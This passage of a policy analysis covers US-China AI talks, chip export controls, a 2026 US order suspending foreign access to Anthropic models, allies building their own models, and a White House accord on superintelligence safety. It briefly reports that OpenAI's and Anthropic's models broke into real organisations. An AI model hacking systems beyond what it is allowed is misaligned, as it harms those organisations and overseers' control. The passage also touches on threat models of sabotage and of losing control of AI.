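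Bessent's argument could keep a cascade going, because it makes a rival's capability a reason to build more capability at home. But the timing of the chip rule does not fit a response to a Chinese breakthrough. The rule followed a scandal over alleged spying and chip smuggling that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, and Washington had already been restricting chip sales to China for years.

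China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reported that on 1 December the ministry accused Washington of using the limits on chips and remote computing to hold back Chinese AI. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

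Chinese commentators were more optimistic. In July, Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among them that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the restrictions may slow China for a few years and leave Washington with less influence over it afterwards.

None of these responses was a preventive attack by one state on another's AI project. Export controls make a rival's project slower and more expensive, but they leave its existing data centres and models intact, so they are much milder than the sabotage threatened under MAIM. However, sabotage may not appear in the public record, because a saboteur has good reason to stay hidden and a developer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

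### What the two governments agreed to discuss

The United States and China held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, under President Biden, and then did not hold another for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been. Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

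The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a regular round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. This may have made the talks more urgent, but it was not the reason for holding them. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported the plan on 21 July.

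Mythos Preview is a more plausible influence because it finished the British test a month before the Beijing summit, but no public evidence shows that it persuaded either leader. Records of what their advisers told them about it would help settle the question.

The two sides also explained the talks differently. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared China was getting ahead. The Iranian team in the Saban Center's game drew a similar conclusion from American offers to talk and became bolder, but nothing suggests that China's leaders did the same in 2026.

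Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

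The channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency game, because a quick and believable message from Beijing might prevent retaliation against the wrong country. But the arrangement places no known limit on what either country may build and gives neither a way to inspect the other's projects. It therefore does little to meet the condition that a pact makes a rival's response unnecessary.

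After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

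The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. As of 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on such requirements would affect the race more directly than an incident channel, because it could delay a model before any rival had to decide how to respond to it.

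Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. Without such scenarios, officials will find it hard to decide which incidents to report to each other.

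## Patrons, allies and access to AI

America's allies are not part of the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada depend mostly on American companies for the strongest AI, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut them off within hours. In the nuclear games, a patron with that much power over its allies quietly restrained them or shielded them from their enemies. With AI, Washington has so far done little to restrain or shield its allies, and has come closer to restraining its own AI companies.

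### What Washington can withhold

An ally that fell out with Washington could lose four things it needs for AI, some of them much faster than others.

| What Washington can withhold | What the ally would lose | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The ability to expand or renew its data centres, though it would keep the chips it had | Over years |
| Cloud computing | Rented computing power for training and running models | At once |
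| The strongest models | The use of those models, unless it had a copy of the weights | At once |
| Intelligence | Warnings about rivals' AI and about weaknesses in its own systems | Perhaps without noticing |

Washington has relied mainly on its power over chips, which it has used mainly against China. In 2023, under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chip-making machines to China. This meant giving up valuable exports, but both countries remained free to build any AI they liked. The nuclear equivalent would have been asking West Germany not to sell reactors to an enemy, rather than to give up a bomb of its own.

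Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and the parts AI depends on, has a similar purpose. Washington planned to warn partners that they could not join if they signed with Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. That condition concerns whose side a country takes and does not limit what it builds.

*Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, quotes an interview in which President Trump complained that Europe builds too little: "They're losing their way entrepreneurially." President Kennedy made no similar complaint about West Germany's lack of a nuclear bomb.

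### The order of 12 June

Access to models is a newer form of leverage, and at first a company controlled that access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe, and only Germany's agency confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic.

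Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to Mythos, while three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests a favour to an ally but does not prove one.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

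The US government had found weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse, according to TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it could not reliably block only foreigners, so it shut off both models for everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without access.

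Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale. Anthropic also resumed a programme that it had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the department can reimpose the controls whenever it chooses.

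Washington demanded nothing of its allies, so this was not restraint in the nuclear sense. De Gaulle knew in 1945 what he had to do to get American supplies again, but Germany and Japan could do nothing to regain access in June 2026 because the problem was with Anthropic's safeguards.

The June order showed that the United States might carry out a threat to cut off an ally. Allies would probably believe such a threat from a government willing to cut off customers in its own country. However, Gerzhoy found that threats restrained West Germany only when combined with an assurance that protection would continue if it complied. The order weakened any such assurance because it affected allies that had done nothing wrong. An ally that may lose access however it behaves has less reason to comply and more reason to build its own models.

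### Allies that build their own models

Some allies are already doing so. In October 2026 the French company Mistral previewed a model with about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A model's size is a poor guide to its ability, so this does not show that Mistral had caught up with American developers. But after Anthropic turned away EU regulators, Mistral had reportedly already been in talks to supply European banks with a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos.

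A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't." Cohere would gain from such a policy, so he is not a neutral source. Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should instead help design controls on AI, rather than have controls imposed on them.

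An ally that built its own models would no longer depend on access to American ones, which Washington can cut off within hours. It would still need chips, and the best ones are mostly American designs. But cutting off chips would take years to have much effect, so Washington would find it harder, though not impossible, to restrain the ally.

Washington might also come to want its allies to give up their own AI projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. One of their open questions is how the US project could absorb other countries' projects. An allied government would then be in a position much closer to West Germany's, with a patron that wanted it to give up its own programme. Barnett and Scher rate the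 risks of war and of losing control of AI as high in that future.

### What an AI guarantee might promise

A patron's protection of an ally depends on what the ally's enemies expect the patron to do. A patron could make at least three promises about AI, which differ in who has to believe them.

| Promise | Danger it addresses | Who has to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| To retaliate if someone attacks the ally's AI projects | Sabotage or missile attack | The enemy |
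| To use the patron's best models to find and fix weaknesses in the ally's systems | Cyberattacks by a rival with strong AI | Nobody, if the repairs work |
| To share the benefits of superintelligence | Falling hopelessly behind | The ally |

No government appears to have publicly promised to retaliate for an attack on an ally's AI projects. The closest commitment is NATO's position, since 2014, that a cyberattack could trigger its members' duty to defend one another. That might cover a devastating attack on a country's data centres, but an enemy could doubt that it covers quiet sabotage of one company's training run. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the argument about AI at NATO's July 2026 summit in Ankara was over which allies could use American models, and that it was confined to informal conversations.

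American-owned data centres in allied countries might make a guarantee more believable, as American troops in Europe did during the Cold War, though the effect would be weaker. Google, for example, has data centres in Europe and Asia. But on 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He had not yet told his staff about the idea, so it may come to nothing. If he carried it out, less American property would be at risk in allied countries, which would also have less computing power nearby.

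Help with defence is easier to believe than a promise to retaliate. If engineers have used an American model to find weaknesses in a country's power grid and have repaired them, an attack may fail whether or not the enemy thinks Washington would respond. A patron that provides this help over the internet can also withdraw it. A firm military guarantee reduces the patron's influence over its ally, but a generous supply of defensive AI could increase that influence, because the ally would come to rely on the AI for protection.

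The same feature makes the help unreliable for the ally. The June order took the newest models away from defenders as well as attackers. ENISA, whose job is to help protect Europe against cyberattacks, had no say in it. Repairs already made would last if access ended, but new weaknesses keep appearing. An ally that wanted dependable protection would probably ask for a copy of the model that it could run itself, because Washington could not take that back.

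### A Canadian view

A workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 gives some idea of how an ally's officials think about these choices. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed scenarios for 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. Nobody played a government, so nobody had to choose a policy and then deal with another country's response.

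In one scenario, only China had superintelligence, and its owners could control it. Some participants called this the worst thing that could possibly happen, and no one identified any benefits. Several thought American superintelligence would be less dangerous because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some participants thought the practical course was "to hope to be on their good side". The question was serious because Trump was saying at the time that Canada should become an American state.

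Participants were still worried when the only superintelligence was American. They expected a company's chief executive to have ultimate control. Other people could pay for access, but the owner would reserve the most advanced and dangerous uses. Several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, and one suggested that an adversary might start one to limit American dominance before the gap grew too wide. Canada would be next door to the target, with no control over the system that had provoked the attack.

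The policies listed for this scenario included diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever controlled the superintelligence, so Canada might have to sanction its own patron. They also included new international bodies and plans for surviving a collapse of society, but no American promise to protect Canada. The participants may have taken that protection for granted, or they may have thought a promise from an all-powerful patron would be worth little.

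The workshop took place more than a year before the June order, which shut out Canadians along with everyone else. In *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, published by the Canadian outlet BetaKit, Rieger (2026) wrote that the decision shocked the technology industry. The workshop's participants might now be less willing to rely on American goodwill.

### Offering a share in return for restraint

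A patron could reward an ally for staying out of the race rather than threaten it. Kreps and colleagues include a similar idea for preventing attacks on AGI projects. Karl Mueller suggests that technology-sharing agreements could make other states more content with the status quo than they would be after an attack. Barnett and Scher consider it an open research question whether benefit sharing could help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement.

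A simple calculation suggests that this bargain would be much cheaper to strike with allies than with rivals. Let q be a country's chance of winning the race, V the value of winning and I the cost of taking part. Racing is worth qV − I on average. If the country accepts a share S of the prize for staying out, it gets SV. It should therefore accept if:

S > q − I / V

Suppose the prize for winning the race is worth 100 and taking part costs 5. A superpower with an even chance of winning would want more than 45% of the prize to stay out, while a middle power with a one-in-ten chance would accept anything over 5%. This calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe, but a middle power could do little to reduce that risk by staying out while the superpowers raced.

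A patron may see no reason to make the bargain with an ally that was unlikely to win the race anyway. Allies would have a stronger case if they offered something the patron needed, such as Dutch chip-making machines. But the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, while Washington was restricting their access to the strongest models, so they do not seem to have used their position to get guaranteed access in return.

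The other problem is that nobody could make the winner pay. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest putting superintelligence under an international organisation whose members include rival military powers, so that if one tried to seize the system, the others could threaten to retaliate. They argue that even citizens of established democracies might be safer under this arrangement than with their own government in sole control. For Canada, it would mean relying partly on China to hold the United States to its word, whereas a nuclear patron is supposed to protect its ally from a common enemy.

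### Washington as a patron to its own companies

The June order seems closer to nuclear restraint in the case of Anthropic than in the case of America's allies. Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its models, and the government wanted a specific problem fixed. One difference is that Anthropic complied the same day, whereas West Germany held out for more than a decade. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government on the risks had produced "significant progress". Limited access followed, and then full release.

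The government treated OpenAI similarly to Anthropic. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June with restricted access, and the government approved customers one by one. This suggests that officials were worried about a class of powerful models, and that the order may not have been a punishment for Anthropic's earlier clash with the Defense Department.

The order mostly restricted who could use the models. It may have slowed Anthropic's research by denying foreign employees access to them, but nothing suggests that the government asked the company to stop building stronger models. Nuclear-style restraint would require such a request, and the government has a reason not to make it, because slowing an American company could help China.

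AI developers use Washington's need for their help against China to resist its demands. On 21 May Trump was about to sign an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 90 days before release. Hours before the ceremony, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to argue that the delay would slow American laboratories against China, and he cancelled the signing. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). The companies had an advantage similar to Pakistan's in the 1980s, when it kept its nuclear programme because Washington needed its help against the Soviet Union.

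Companies submit models for review voluntarily, so the government relies largely on their cooperation to learn what they are building. Part ownership could give it better information. In June Trump said he would look into having AI companies give the American public a stake, and officials had reportedly held early talks about buying shares. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. Closer government control of developers might therefore give allies another reason to build their own models.

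### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main terms. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
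- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations that year, and an outside auditor might catch faults that a company in a hurry had missed or excused. But the accord gives Washington little power as a patron. The audit reports go to each company's board, not to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's.

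The government also did not say what a company would lose by breaking its promise. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It does not call for anyone to slow down. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

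The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This is a small step towards the cartel of states and companies that Vaynman and Volpe propose, but their cartel would give companies reasons to join. Companies that met its standards could charge governments higher prices and get public help with compliance costs, while those that stayed out might lose valuable markets. The accord offers no such rewards and includes no Chinese company. Its standards also concern safety, not the line between military and civilian AI.

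The US government still has much stronger powers than the accord uses, as Anthropic discovered in June. It is hard to predict whether it will use them consistently. Trump's new "super intelligence" task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). A company that dislikes one official's demand may be able to challenge it in court or find another official who will oppose it. Moving abroad would be harder, especially if Trump taxed foreign data centres.

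The accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. The midterm elections in November made this more likely by giving Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress, although Trump could still block a federal law. A legal duty would let the government demand an audit without threatening a company's sales, and a company could no longer avoid the audit by calling the president.
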